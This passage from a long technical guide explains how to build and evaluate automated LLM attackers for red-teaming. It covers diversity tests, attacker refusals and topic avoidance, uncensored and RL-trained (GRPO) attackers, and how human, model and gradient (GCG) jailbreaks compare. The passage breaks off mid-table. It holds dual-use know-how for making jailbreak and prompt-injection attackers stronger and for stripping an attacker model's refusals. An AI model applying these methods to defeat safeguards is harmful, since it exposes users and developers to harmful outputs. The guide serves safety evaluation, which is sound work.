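The same pattern occurs in ordinary text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the result, for 15 rounds. Each text tended to resemble the one from two rounds earlier. They measured this resemblance as 1 minus the average length-adjusted edit distance between texts two rounds apart, so a score of 1 means exact repetition. GPT-4o scored 0.81 and Llama-3-70B scored 0.60.

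Their explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible. If B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B, so the model easily returns to A. Polishing a text or translating it back and forth led to similar cycles. Rewording an attack while keeping its goal is reversible in the same way.

Unlike Gurkan and colleagues, Wang and colleagues applied a kind of selection. The model wrote ten paraphrases in each round, and the chain continued from the most probable one, which favours typical text. Continuing from a random paraphrase instead weakened the cycles with little loss of meaning. An attacker that writes several versions should pick one at random, unless the judge gives a reason to prefer a particular one.

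Other remedies had limited effect. The cycles persisted when the team switched randomly among four prompts and when it alternated among four models. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar lowered GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Replacing 5% of the text with synonyms after each round lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62. When the model was also given the previous paraphrase and told to avoid it, the cycle grew from two steps to three. So showing an attacker model its last attempt may only lengthen the cycle, and a list of all the strategies tried so far is probably a better safeguard.

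### Whether selection gets the search out

A real attacker uses selection, which could make its search wider than that of a chain without it. The median chain in the main experiment reached a new structure in only about nine of its 300 mutations, and the next mutation could undo the change. A selection rule can save each new structure as a seed, which changes the distribution that later mutations start from. AFL assembled its JPEG header this way, but it relied on feedback that a chatbot's flat refusals don't provide.

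Evolutionary systems that use language models have a mixed record. Gurkan and colleagues cite several systems that have discovered useful mathematical programs and algorithms, so a model's narrow range of mutations doesn't prevent success. But many such systems also have a mechanism that protects variety, such as an archive, so their results don't show that selection alone is enough. In LLaMEA, a system that evolves optimisation algorithms, separate runs tended to arrive at structurally similar solutions.

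Digital Red Queen, a 2026 system by Kumar and colleagues, is the closest parallel to an attacker. It uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs fight inside a simulated computer. According to Gurkan and colleagues, populations with different starting programs converged on similar general-purpose strategies, while their code stayed varied. They suggest that selection may sometimes hide structural convergence without preventing it. The game itself could also explain the convergence in strategy, if a few strategies beat most opponents. Digital Red Queen also used an archive, so its results can't show how much of the variety in the code came from selection.

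The result suggests that selection in an automated attacker could produce many differently written prompts that all rely on the same strategy. Rewarding success can narrow the search further, as the section on reinforcement learning describes. A low count in the test without selection is therefore a warning that the operator may be limiting the search, and the builder needs a second run with selection to see whether the full search does better.

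### Running the test on an attacker model

The builder can run most of the test without contacting the target:

1. Fix the model, its instructions, the temperature, the reasoning setting, the number of versions per call and how much history the model sees. A change to any of these makes a different operator.
2. Pick about five seeds from different attack families, and decide in advance which differences count. A simple label for structure is the attack family plus the format, such as a single message, a dialogue or a document. Topic and wording don't count.
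3. Ask for a mutated version of the seed, and accept it if it still pursues the seed's goal. Use it as the next input, without consulting the target or a judge of attack success. If the model can't produce a valid version after five retries, end the chain and record why. Bringing in a fallback model would mix two operators.
4. Run at least five chains of 100 steps from each seed, which gives 2,500 accepted prompts. Extend a few chains to 300 steps to check for late jumps.
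5. Have a classifier label the prompts in shuffled order, and have a person check a sample of the labels.
6. Build a baseline by drawing a family and a format at random for each step and asking the model to write that combination. Label the results in the same way, because the model may not carry out every request.

For each chain, the builder then counts distinct texts and distinct structures, and plots how both counts grow with the number of steps. Two other measures help explain a low count: the share of steps that keep the previous structure, and the share that switch back to the structure from two steps earlier, which reveals two-step cycles.

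The labels limit how high the count can go. With K equally likely combinations and N steps, a random choice is expected to produce

K × (1 − (1 − 1/K)^N)

distinct structures. Ten families and four formats give 40 combinations, so 100 random steps should produce about 37 of them. If the baseline comes close to 37 and the chains average 5, the model can write the other structures but seldom chooses them unprompted. In that case, instructions drawn from a library of strategies should help. If the baseline is also low, the model is failing to write what it is asked for, or the classifier can't tell the structures apart.

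The builder should test about ten wordings, including some that ask for exploratory or structural changes, and repeat the best two with fresh chains. The comparison should also account for rejected outputs. A wording that reaches 30 structures but loses the goal in half its attempts needs about twice as many calls per usable prompt, but it may still be better than one that reaches 5.

The last step is to run a small pilot with the target, the judge and the selection rule switched on, using the same seeds and number of mutations as the chains. If the pilot reaches clearly more structures than the chains did, selection is helping the search to spread. If it reaches no more, a larger budget will mostly produce repeats, and the builder should change the model or its instructions before increasing the budget. The builder should also repeat the test after any later change to the prompt, since wording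 alone changed the average number of structures in Gurkan and colleagues' chains by a factor of about 80.

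## Accounting for refusals by the attacker model

In the test without selection, a chain ends when the attacker model can't write a valid new version of its attack. A common reason is that the model refuses. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write an attack often looks harmful, so many chatbots are prone to refusing it. Fuzzing has no equivalent of these refusals, because havoc edits every file by the same rules.

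### What safety training does to the operator

The most visible effect is refusal, where the operator puts some of its probability on replies that contain no attack. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B to pursue 100 harmful goals against each of three targets, and it produced usable attacks for only 16, 21 and 17 of them. With so few usable attacks, its success rate could not have passed 21%, however weak the target. The smallest attacker in the study, a Qwen-3 model less than a hundredth of the size, attacked the full range of goals and succeeded on 65% of them on average.

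Safety training can also make the attacker model write attacks that no longer pursue the harmful goal. For example, an attacker told to get instructions for forging a document might ask how banks detect forgeries. Rahman and colleagues found that most of the attacks Llama did complete were weak, and that some of its failures had the right format but contained no attack. Such attempts can distort the results in either direction. A judge that checks only whether the target answered will count a harmless answer as a success, while one that checks the answer against the original goal will count a failure, as though the target had resisted a real attack.

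The least visible effect is avoidance of whole topics. An attacker that chooses its own goals, as ASPIRE does, could avoid a topic without ever refusing, so its log would show no problem. The builder can detect this only by comparing the attacks with a list of topics written in advance. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier tests and methods in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* and concluded that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

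The strength of these effects depends on the model and the set-up. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models attack nine targets with 70 harmful requests. DeepSeek-R1 got at least one target to give an answer with the highest harm grade on 90% of the requests, though it often withdrew on ethical grounds once it had succeeded. Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.9%. It revealed its tactics to the target, and it sometimes confused its role and tried to prevent the attack, which moved the conversation to safe topics. Yet smaller Qwen-3 models were the only attackers that Rahman and colleagues found consistently willing. A model's family is therefore a poor guide to its willingness, so the builder has to test the exact model and prompt.

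Feffer and colleagues turned reasoning off in their attacker, GLM-4.7-Flash, because it led to refusals. This may have narrowed the attacker's exploration, since the models that Gurkan and colleagues tested with and without reasoning explored more widely with it on.

### How the denominator hides untested topics

Suppose a tester asks an attacker model for 200 attacks on each of three topics, with these invented results:

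| Topic | Requests | Refused | Off-goal | Real attacks | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 200 | 10 | 10 | 180 | 36 |
| Malware | 200 | 120 | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Poisons | 200 | 196 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Real attacks succeeded 20% of the time on both fraud and malware, and the target received no real attacks on poisons. If the tester discards the refusals and divides successes by everything sent to the target, the success rates are 19% for fraud, 5% for malware and 0% for poisons. This makes the target seem almost four times as vulnerable to fraud requests as to malware requests.

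Counting refusals as failed attacks makes the error worse, giving success rates of 18% for fraud and 2% for malware. Dividing successes by real attacks gives the right comparison, but the resulting 20% for malware is based on only 4 successes in 20 attacks, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6% to 44%. Even that 20% may be too low, because the attacks that get past the attacker model's safety training are likely to be the milder ones.

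A pooled figure hides the gap completely. Real attacks succeeded 40 times in 200, or 20%, but 180 of those attacks were about fraud.

The table also shows that more requests would help for malware. One malware request in ten gave a real attack, so matching the 180 fraud attacks would take about 1,800 requests. For poisons, 200 requests gave no real attacks, so the yield is probably below 1.5%, and those attacks need a different author.

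Unlike refusals by the attacker, refusals by the target are results of the test, but they can still make a comparison misleading. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, 2026) shows this for two Anthropic models. A method that searches through a branching tree of rewritten prompts succeeded in 8.5% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 5.0% on Fable 5. But Fable 5 returned empty replies more often, and among attempts that got a non-empty reply, the rates were 10.1% and 9.7%. Empty replies do protect the public, so both pairs of figures are worth reporting. If a log records only "no harmful answer", its readers can't distinguish an empty reply from an attack that the attacker never wrote.

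### ADVERSA and its purpose-trained attacker

Owiredu-Ashley (2026) reports in *ADVERSA* that, in preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. At that rate, a tester needs about seven requests to get one attack. Owiredu-Ashley therefore fine-tuned Llama-3.1-70B on 10,724 examples to serve as the attacker.

The new attacker pursued five goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each pairing. It broke the target in four of the 15 conversations. It also refused to write an attack three times, always against Gemini and on the two goals involving malicious code. Those two conversations ran for ten rounds each, so Gemini faced 17 attacks in them instead of 20. Owiredu-Ashley points out that this inflates Gemini's apparent resistance. The loss is small, and one conversation per pairing is too few to tell whether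 the topic, the target's replies or chance caused the refusals.

Longer conversations caused a bigger problem. In early 30-round runs, the attacker began to abandon its goal and copy the target's friendly tone after about 15 rounds. By the last ten rounds, it was thanking the target for its insights. This probably happened because the attacker was trained on single messages, while a long conversation fills up with the target's polite, helpful text. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations to ten rounds and added an instruction not to drift.

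Drift makes long tests hard to interpret. In conversations that didn't end in a success, harmfulness scores settled near the bottom of the scale in later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the targets had recognised a persistent attacker. But the scores would also fall if the attacks became weaker, and the judges couldn't check for this because they saw only the target's replies. Scoring the attacker's messages as well would distinguish the two explanations.

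Evaluators seldom break attacker refusals down by topic. Rahman and colleagues give completion rates for each target but not for each kind of goal, and ADVERSA reports three refusals, which are too few to estimate a rate. A tester therefore can't look up which topics a current model will avoid.

### Willingness and skill

An obvious way to avoid refusals is to use an uncensored attacker, a model modified to remove its refusals. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Learning to Attack and Defend* by comparing uncensored models with attackers they trained for the task.

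In their single-message training, the attacker writes eight attacks on the same goal, and GPT-4.1 answers each one. A judge then scores the results, and training makes the attacks that scored above the group's average more likely. The judge gives each answer marks from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d), and combines them as

a × (c + d) / 200

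Because a multiplies the rest, an attacker gains little by dropping the goal. A detailed but harmless answer that barely relates to the goal, with a = 1, c = 0 and d = 10, scores 0.05. An answer with a = 9 and c = d = 8 scores 0.72. A second score rates the attack in the same way, with faithfulness to the goal as the multiplier. This score is zero if the attacker seems to be answering the harmful request instead of writing an attack. If the attacker reasons before it writes, a third score covers the reasoning.

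These are the success rates against GPT-4.1 on held-out goals from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests:

| Attacker | Single message | Up to five turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, unmodified | 23.3% | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, uncensored | 22.5% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, trained to attack | 79.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, unmodified | 0.0% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning, trained to attack | 79.1% | not tested |

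Removing refusals from the 14B model did not improve its results, so refusals were probably not its main limit. The other uncensored models scored between 2.5% and 14.1% with a single message. The reasoning model initially identified the task as adversarial and censored its output. About ten training steps overcame this self-censorship, and further training improved its attacks.

Willingness and skill are therefore separate limits. In the earlier formula f × p, removing refusals can raise f, the share of attempts the model carries out, to at most 1. If p is tiny, the search will still find almost nothing.

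The comparison favours the trained attackers somewhat, since GPT-4.1 was also the target during their training. But the trained 14B model succeeded 69 to 78% of the time with single messages against three smaller models that weren't used in its training. The uncensored models were fairly small, and larger ones may be better attackers. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that training narrowed the attacks to a few framings.

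A good search procedure can make up for some of an attacker's missing skill. An uncensored GPT-4o succeeded 11.6% of the time in ordinary multi-turn attacks and 45.8% when it followed Crescendo, a published method of gradual escalation. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence used uncensored attackers of about 30 billion parameters with several search methods, and found 620 to 1,315 harmful answers from each of three Anthropic models. Uncensored attackers are useful, but a low success rate from one is weak evidence about the target until the tester has measured the attacker's skill.

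### Choosing who writes the attacks

The evaluator's choice depends on access, cost and the risk of misuse. A developer can use an internal "helpful-only" model, which it has not trained to refuse, as OpenAI did in some experiments before building GPT-Red. This is the simplest option for the few companies that have such a model, but outside testers usually can't get one. They may not need one for every kind of goal. OpenAI found that ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as human testers at writing single prompt injections, so refusals were apparently not a serious obstacle for that task.

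Outside testers can run an uncensored open-weight model on their own hardware as the attacker, which makes comparisons between topics easier to trust. For example, the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence found that tree search broke Opus 4.8 on 18.6% of child-safety requests but only 3.3% of those about intellectual property. If the attacker had refused more often on child safety, the true gap could have been larger than the measured one. However, the institute had to switch to a newer attacker before testing Fable 5.1, so some of Fable 5.1's higher failure rate may be due to the new attacker.

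Training an attacker makes it more skilled, but the computing power required varies greatly. Owiredu-Ashley's fine-tuning took about ten hours on one graphics processor, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used a machine with four. GPT-Red's training run was far larger.

A trained attacker is also a ready-made tool for misuse, especially if its attacks work on models it was not trained against. Rahman and colleagues call for shared testing facilities with restricted access. ADVERSA's release plan includes the attacker model but withholds the successful prompts. Withholding them offers little protection if anyone can run the model to write more. The evaluator should also keep the attacker separate from any model meant for the public. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, trained the attacker and defender as separate models, partly because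 a model that writes harmful attacks on request is unsafe as a defender.

People can write attacks on topics that the attacker model refuses. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes testing the company's first open-weight model by hand and adding automated attackers in only some harm categories. People are slower than automated attackers, so they will cover fewer variations. They also have to read disturbing material, but automation doesn't remove that burden. Feffer and colleagues automated their attacks and still read accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed the answers.

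A sensible plan is to start with an ordinary model and count how many real attacks it writes on each topic. The evaluator can then use an uncensored or trained attacker for topics where the ordinary model writes few, and people where it writes almost none. If different attackers cover different topics, they should all also attack one shared topic. Otherwise, a difference between two topics may only reflect who wrote the attacks.

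### What to log

For each topic, the evaluator should log the number of requests, refusals, off-goal attempts, real attacks and successes. The log should also include the attacker's exact version, instructions and reasoning setting, because changing any of these can change the refusal rate. For conversations, the evaluator should record the round of each refusal and the first round in which the attacker strayed from its goal.

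Refusals are usually easy to recognise, but off-goal attacks need a separate check. Paulus and colleagues use a language model to decide whether each attack keeps the meaning of the original request. In their training, an unfaithful attack always loses to a faithful one. An evaluator can use the same kind of check without any training, while a person reviews a sample from every topic. The check should use only the attack, so that the target's answer can't influence the label.

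The evaluator should also set a minimum number of real attacks that a topic must reach before its success rate is published. If the attacks are independent, 60 real attacks without a success rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 5% for that attacker's usual attacks. With 20 attacks, the limit is about 14%. The results should list a topic with no real attacks as "not tested", with its number of refusals.

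## Comparing the attacker's style with human and gradient-based attacks

An attacker model that writes real attacks on every topic may still write them all in the same style. Unless told otherwise, a chatbot tends to write complete, correctly spelled and polite sentences, and the typicality bias described earlier strengthens this tendency. Its output therefore rarely includes the angry, misspelled or half-finished messages that real users often send. If the target handles such messages badly, the search may never expose this weakness.

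### How recognisable a model's writing is

To measure how much models differ in style, *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin et al., 2025) collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots and trained a classifier to identify which chatbot wrote each answer. The classifier was right on 97.1% of held-out answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. With only the first token of each answer, accuracy was about 50%. Shuffling the words in every answer lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, so much of what distinguishes the models is their choice of words.

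Instructions about length and format did little to hide the signature. For four smaller models, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% with an instruction to write one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% with an instruction to use plain text. Changing the temperature also barely alters a model's style. A classifier correctly identified which of five temperatures one model had used only 37.9% of the time.

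The team also tested whether rewriting the answers removes the signature. GPT-4o mini rewrote them, and the team trained new classifiers on the rewritten versions. Accuracy was 91.4% after paraphrasing, 91.8% after translation into Chinese and 58.1% after summarising. Because one model did all the rewriting, the remaining differences probably come largely from what each chatbot said and how much detail it gave. A classifier trained only on the original wording might do worse on the rewritten texts.

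These were answers to ordinary requests, so the percentages may not carry over to attacks. Still, a round of paraphrasing is unlikely to make one model's attacks resemble a range of human ones. Fine-tuning also passes on a model's style. When Sun and colleagues trained two copies of one model, each on answers from a different model, a classifier told the copies apart 98.9% of the time. An attacker trained on another model's attacks may therefore inherit that model's style.

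### What a fluent writer leaves out

People write short attacks when they are rewarded for it, as in the competition that Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran for *The Attacker Moves Second*, whose scoring deducted a point for every token. A chatbot has no such incentive and tends to give long explanations. Testers hired by Li, Han and colleagues (2024) for *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* found that a direct request was worth trying first against some defences, but an attacker model told to be ingenious may never send one.

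Mistakes in wording can matter too. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson et al., 2025) describes an automated session that got protected data out of a chatbot on its 614th attempt, with a request that misspelled the name of the protected table. A careful writer would have corrected the misspelling, but it may not be the whole explanation, because other wording had also changed.

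Stock openings are a particular weakness because a defender can learn to recognise them, and training an attacker can make its openings more uniform, as the next section shows.

A model can depart from its usual style in response to feedback. Nasr and colleagues built a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, and it tried several languages, misspellings, encodings and document formats without being specifically prompted to. The builder therefore has to count how often each form appears in the attacker's output, as with attack strategies.

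It is harder to get a model to sustain an attack over many turns. In Li and colleagues' study of harmful requests, 91.62% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn, and some were a series of questions that each looked harmless. ADVERSA's attacker drifted from its goal in long conversations, as the previous section described. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations exposed failures that single prompts with the same goals missed, although a separate tool wrote the single prompts, which may explain part of the gap. *MT-JailBench* (2026) notes that success over many turns also depends on when the attacker retries, changes direction or stops, and on how many turns it gets. These rules are worth testing separately from the attacker's writing.

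### People, models and token-level optimisation on the same targets

Token-level optimisation produces text that neither people nor chatbots would write. The best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), adds a short string of tokens to a harmful request. It uses the target's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make a compliant answer more likely, tests a batch of them, and keeps the best. Nasr and colleagues give a figure of 256,000 queries for a 20-token string, from 500 steps of 512 queries each. GCG doesn't select for readability, so the string is often gibberish. It also needs the target's weights, which rules out most commercial models.

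Li and colleagues compared all three sources of attacks on 240 harmful requests. The targets were versions of Llama-3-8B with different published defences (RR, LAT and DERTA). PAIR, the language-model attacker, revises its prompt after each reply. In the last row, a request counts as broken if any of six automated methods succeeded on it.

| Attack | RR | LAT | DERTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, several turns | 51.7% | 75.4% | 87.9% |
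| PAIR | 5.4% | 5.8% | 29.6% |
| GCG | 2.9% | 2.9% | 35.0% |
| Any of six automated methods | 8.3% | 10.0% | 68.3% |

Each tester had up to 30 minutes per request, and a second or third tester could start over if earlier attempts failed. Successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average. The testers could hold a conversation, while every automated method had to succeed with a single message, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human skill. Li and colleagues warn that human testing cost orders of magnitude more than the automated attacks.

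Against DERTA, no automated method broke more than 35.0% of the requests alone, but together they broke 68.3%, so they must often have succeeded on different requests.

Automated results can also rank defences wrongly. Earlier tests reported no successes for any of the automated prompt attacks on a fourth defence, CYGNET, so it looked stronger than RR. But the human testers broke CYGNET on 70.4% of requests, more often than they broke RR. The earlier tests may have used a different system prompt, so the size of the reversal is uncertain.

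Nasr and colleagues gave automated attackers more resources and let them adapt to each defence. They tested 12 defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero, and raised the rate above 90% for most of them. Against one defence, GCG reached 96% and an attacker trained by reinforcement learning reached 98%. The team still calls gradient methods unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large, unpredictable effects.

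As a group, people did better than the automated search on 29 prompt injection scenarios that both attacked. Every scenario was broken by at least one person, while the search broke 69% with up to 800 queries per scenario. But hundreds of people could attempt a scenario, and the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two broke fewer than the search did.

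### Where automated attackers did better

Mulla and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 public challenges, many of which involved extracting a secret from a chatbot. Users who automated at least some of their attempts at a challenge solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Users who automated did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, though on some challenges there were only a handful of them. "Automated" here covers any script, including simple ones that substitute words in a template.

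*Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports a larger gap on the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B. Its automated system found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while manual testing by experts found 12 with the same evaluation budget. The system's creators ran this test on a single model, but a larger number of attempts doesn't explain the result.

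GPT-Red's lead over human testers, described in the first section, was measured on scenarios from a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the competition's 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A few skilled participants had a disproportionate effect on the results. Successes accumulated at a steady rate throughout, but participants could reuse strategies that had worked, so the steady rate doesn't mean they kept finding new ones.

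*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks saved from this series of competitions succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The paper's own attacker, a group of agents that share notes and their best attempts, could still inject instructions into models that had looked robust. Every target became less resistant as the attacker became more capable.

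That contrast doesn't show that people can no longer break these models, because the human attacks were fixed texts written for earlier models, while the agents adapted to each target. The agents' goals were also harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, which a model has less reason to refuse. Old human prompts looked just as weak in Diao and colleagues' tests, where none of the four public collections they classed as human-written succeeded more than 7.7% of the time on any of eight models. To find out what people can do now, a tester has to hire people to attack current models.

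### How effort, feedback and task type change the result

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in effort. In Mulla and colleagues' data, automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. If every attempt had a 1% chance of working, a session of 8 attempts would succeed 8% of the time and a session of 472 would succeed 99% of the time. The measured gap in success rates was only 22 percentage points, so either individual manual attempts were better or people mainly automated the harder challenges. The study's first labelling rule also tied automation to persistence, because it classed sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual. People who soon gave up were therefore mostly counted as manual.

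Writing attacks by hand is expensive. For *Render Before Reading* (2026), seven experts spent 144 hours and about $20,000 writing 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. Each successful attack therefore cost about $52 and took about 22 minutes of work. The study also pools human and automated attacks, because different attacks break different combinations of task and goal.

Feedback also helps attackers. With single attacks in the competition scenarios, GPT-5.5 only matched people, but it did better when it could query the target first. In a separate OpenAI test, an attacker that could see the results of its earlier queries succeeded more often than one given the same number of independent tries. GPT-Red sometimes also receives the target's token probabilities and full record of actions, which a person using a chat window doesn't get. A fair comparison should give human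 and automated attackers the same information.

The evidence on task type is less clear. Mulla and colleagues conclude that automation suits systematic exploration and that people do better on tasks that need a creative leap. But manual solvers were 6.7 times faster on one challenge that they class as systematic, possibly because people solved the easy cases before anyone thought of writing a script. Li and colleagues found that requests for harassment or bullying were harder for automated attackers than for people, which is some evidence that the subject of the request also matters.

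A builder can reasonably have people look for new strategies and attacks that take long conversations, and have models try many variations of whatever people find. Gradient methods are worth adding when the weights are available, mainly because they find text that people and models would never write.

### The same strategy in different words

A strategy is the idea behind an attack, such as presenting a harmful action as a required step in the user's task. The attack's style is how the attacker expresses that idea, including its length, tone, spelling and language. Damianakis and Psounis note that Google rewards Gemini 4's red-teaming system for finding new techniques but not for new wordings. Rewarding new techniques is a sensible way to widen a search, but wording can still decide whether a known technique works.

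MetaSecAlign is a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks. A fixed set of attacks succeeded against it only 2% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded 96% of the time. Yet the team noticed no completely new strategy in the search's output. The defence had apparently learned to resist particular forms of attack, and known strategies worked again once the search had reworded them and fitted them to each task.

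*Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (Mitra, 2026) records strategy and encoding separately, so their combined effects are visible. On GPT-4o-mini, encoded text with hypothetical framing scored 0.8 out of 1, while encoded text without it scored about 0.4, which indicates an ambiguous reply. A tester who tried only encoding would have underestimated the weakness. Mitra estimates that the scoring method, a simple check for refusal phrases, was wrong about 12% of the time.

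### A rewriting check

To test how much an attacker's results depend on its style, the builder can rewrite the attacker's prompts in other styles and run them again. The sample should include about 100 successful attacks and 100 failed ones, from several families. Each attack gets several versions, such as a blunt and misspelled one, a very formal one, one without the usual opening, and translations into two or three languages. *M2S* (2025) similarly changes the number of turns by condensing human conversations into single prompts.

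A language model can do most of the rewriting, but it may correct the mistakes it was told to include. A person should check a sample for style, and a labeller who doesn't know the results should confirm that each version keeps the original goal and strategy. For translations, the judge must also be reliable in the target language.

The comparison needs two controls. The first is to run the original again, because an attack selected for having worked once may have been lucky. The second is a paraphrase in the original style, which measures the effect of changing the words at all. Suppose 100 previously successful attacks give these invented results before and after the developer trains the target to resist the attacker:

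| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Original, run again | 60% | 4% |
| Paraphrase in the same style | 57% | 9% |
| Blunt and misspelled | 50% | 41% |
| Translated | 66% | 58% |

The training nearly eliminated attacks in the attacker's own style but barely affected the same strategies in other styles. A tester who used only the original attacker would have reported a fall from 60% to 4%.

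Because every version comes from the same 100 attacks, the builder should compare them in pairs. Suppose that before training, 25 attacks worked only in the original version and 15 only in the blunt version. The original's success rate is 10 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of about plus or minus 12 points, so the difference could be chance. Suppose that after training, 2 worked only in the original and 39 only in the blunt version. The blunt version's success rate is now 37 points higher, plus or minus about 10, which is clear evidence that the defence depends on style.

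If many of the 100 failed attacks succeed when rewritten bluntly or translated, and far fewer succeed when rerun unchanged, the attacker had the right strategies but wrote them in a style the target could resist. The builder should then choose a random style and language for each attempt and add them to the attacker's instructions.

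## Training an attacker with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning updates an attacker model's weights so that the mutation operator is more likely to produce attacks that the judge scores highly. Instructions can also change how the model writes, but they leave its weights unchanged. Training makes other attacks less likely, including some that would also have worked, and these can become too unlikely for the attacker to find.

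### One group of 16 attacks

Bullwinkel and colleagues and Tava both trained their attackers with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares each attack with other attacks on the same goal. In Tava's version, the attacker writes 16 attacks on one goal, the defender answers each one, and the judge gives a reward r of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Each attack then gets an advantage,

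A = (r − r̄) / σ

where r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is its standard deviation.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks succeed. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of the tokens in the four successful attacks and lowers the probability of those in the twelve failures.

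A successful attack gets a larger advantage when fewer others in its group succeed. If one attack in a group of 16 works, its advantage is +3.87, and if 15 work, each gets +0.26. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, warns that the reward curve then flattens, which is easy to mistake for a finished run. In Tava's first study, the share of groups the attacker could learn from rose from 39% early in training to 89% at the end.

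Two safeguards limit each update. For each token, let ρ be its current probability divided by its probability when the update began. The update maximises

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range 0.8 to 1.2 with the nearer limit. Once a successful attack's token has become 20% more likely, raising it further brings no gain. The other safeguard, called a KL penalty, is the same kind of penalty for moving away from the original model that preference training uses.

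### Why common attacks become more common

The advantage depends only on whether an attack worked, not on how unusual it was. Suppose three of the four successes use fictional framing and the fourth asks for a translation. All four have the same advantage, but the update reinforces fictional framing three times as much in total because it appears three times. Fictional framing will then probably make up an even larger share of the next group.

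Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, worked out the mathematics of this loop. If two kinds of successful output have probabilities π₁ and π₂, the expected change in log(π₁/π₂) at each update is

η × A⁺ × K × (π₁ − π₂)

where η is the effective learning rate, A⁺ is the advantage that all successes in the group share, and K is the group size. The change is positive whenever the first kind is more common, so the gap tends to widen, and it widens faster as it grows.

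An output with a probability far below 1/K seldom appears in a group of K, so training can rarely reinforce its successes. With groups of 16, an attack family with a probability of 1% appears in about 15% of groups, and one with a probability of 0.1% appears in 1.6%. A family that works on many goals has more chances to be reinforced, because the attacker trains on many groups at once.

The reward doesn't require this narrowing, since an attacker that always uses one reliable strategy gets the same reward as one that divides its attempts among ten equally reliable ones. In a small artificial task, Lochab and colleagues started GRPO with equal probabilities for every correct output, and it still concentrated on one of them, determined by chance early in training. Their other experiments used mathematics problems, not attacks, and they left out the KL penalty.

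That omission may matter. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) reports that in a toy problem with two equally rewarded regions, GRPO kept both with any KL penalty above zero. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a grid where 35 paths led to one outcome and 7 led to another with the same reward. With GRPO, the policy stopped reaching the second outcome, even when given a bonus for varied choices. Attack writing is probably closer to the grid, since some strategies can be worded in many more ways than others.

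A strong KL penalty also has a drawback for attackers. *PISmith* (2026), which presents a prompt-injection attacker, notes that the penalty pulls the attacker back towards a general-purpose model with little knowledge of effective attacks.

### Varying the words but not the strategy

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two ways to keep their attackers from narrowing to a few framings. Both act on token entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The first, adapted from *PISmith*, adds a reward for entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, where the attacker tends to commit to a strategy. The second, on-policy entropy-flow optimisation (OPEFO), rebalances the parts of each update that raise and lower entropy.

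They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-14B for 200 steps against GPT-4.1, changing only the remedy, and then had each copy write eight attacks on every test goal:

| Measure | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
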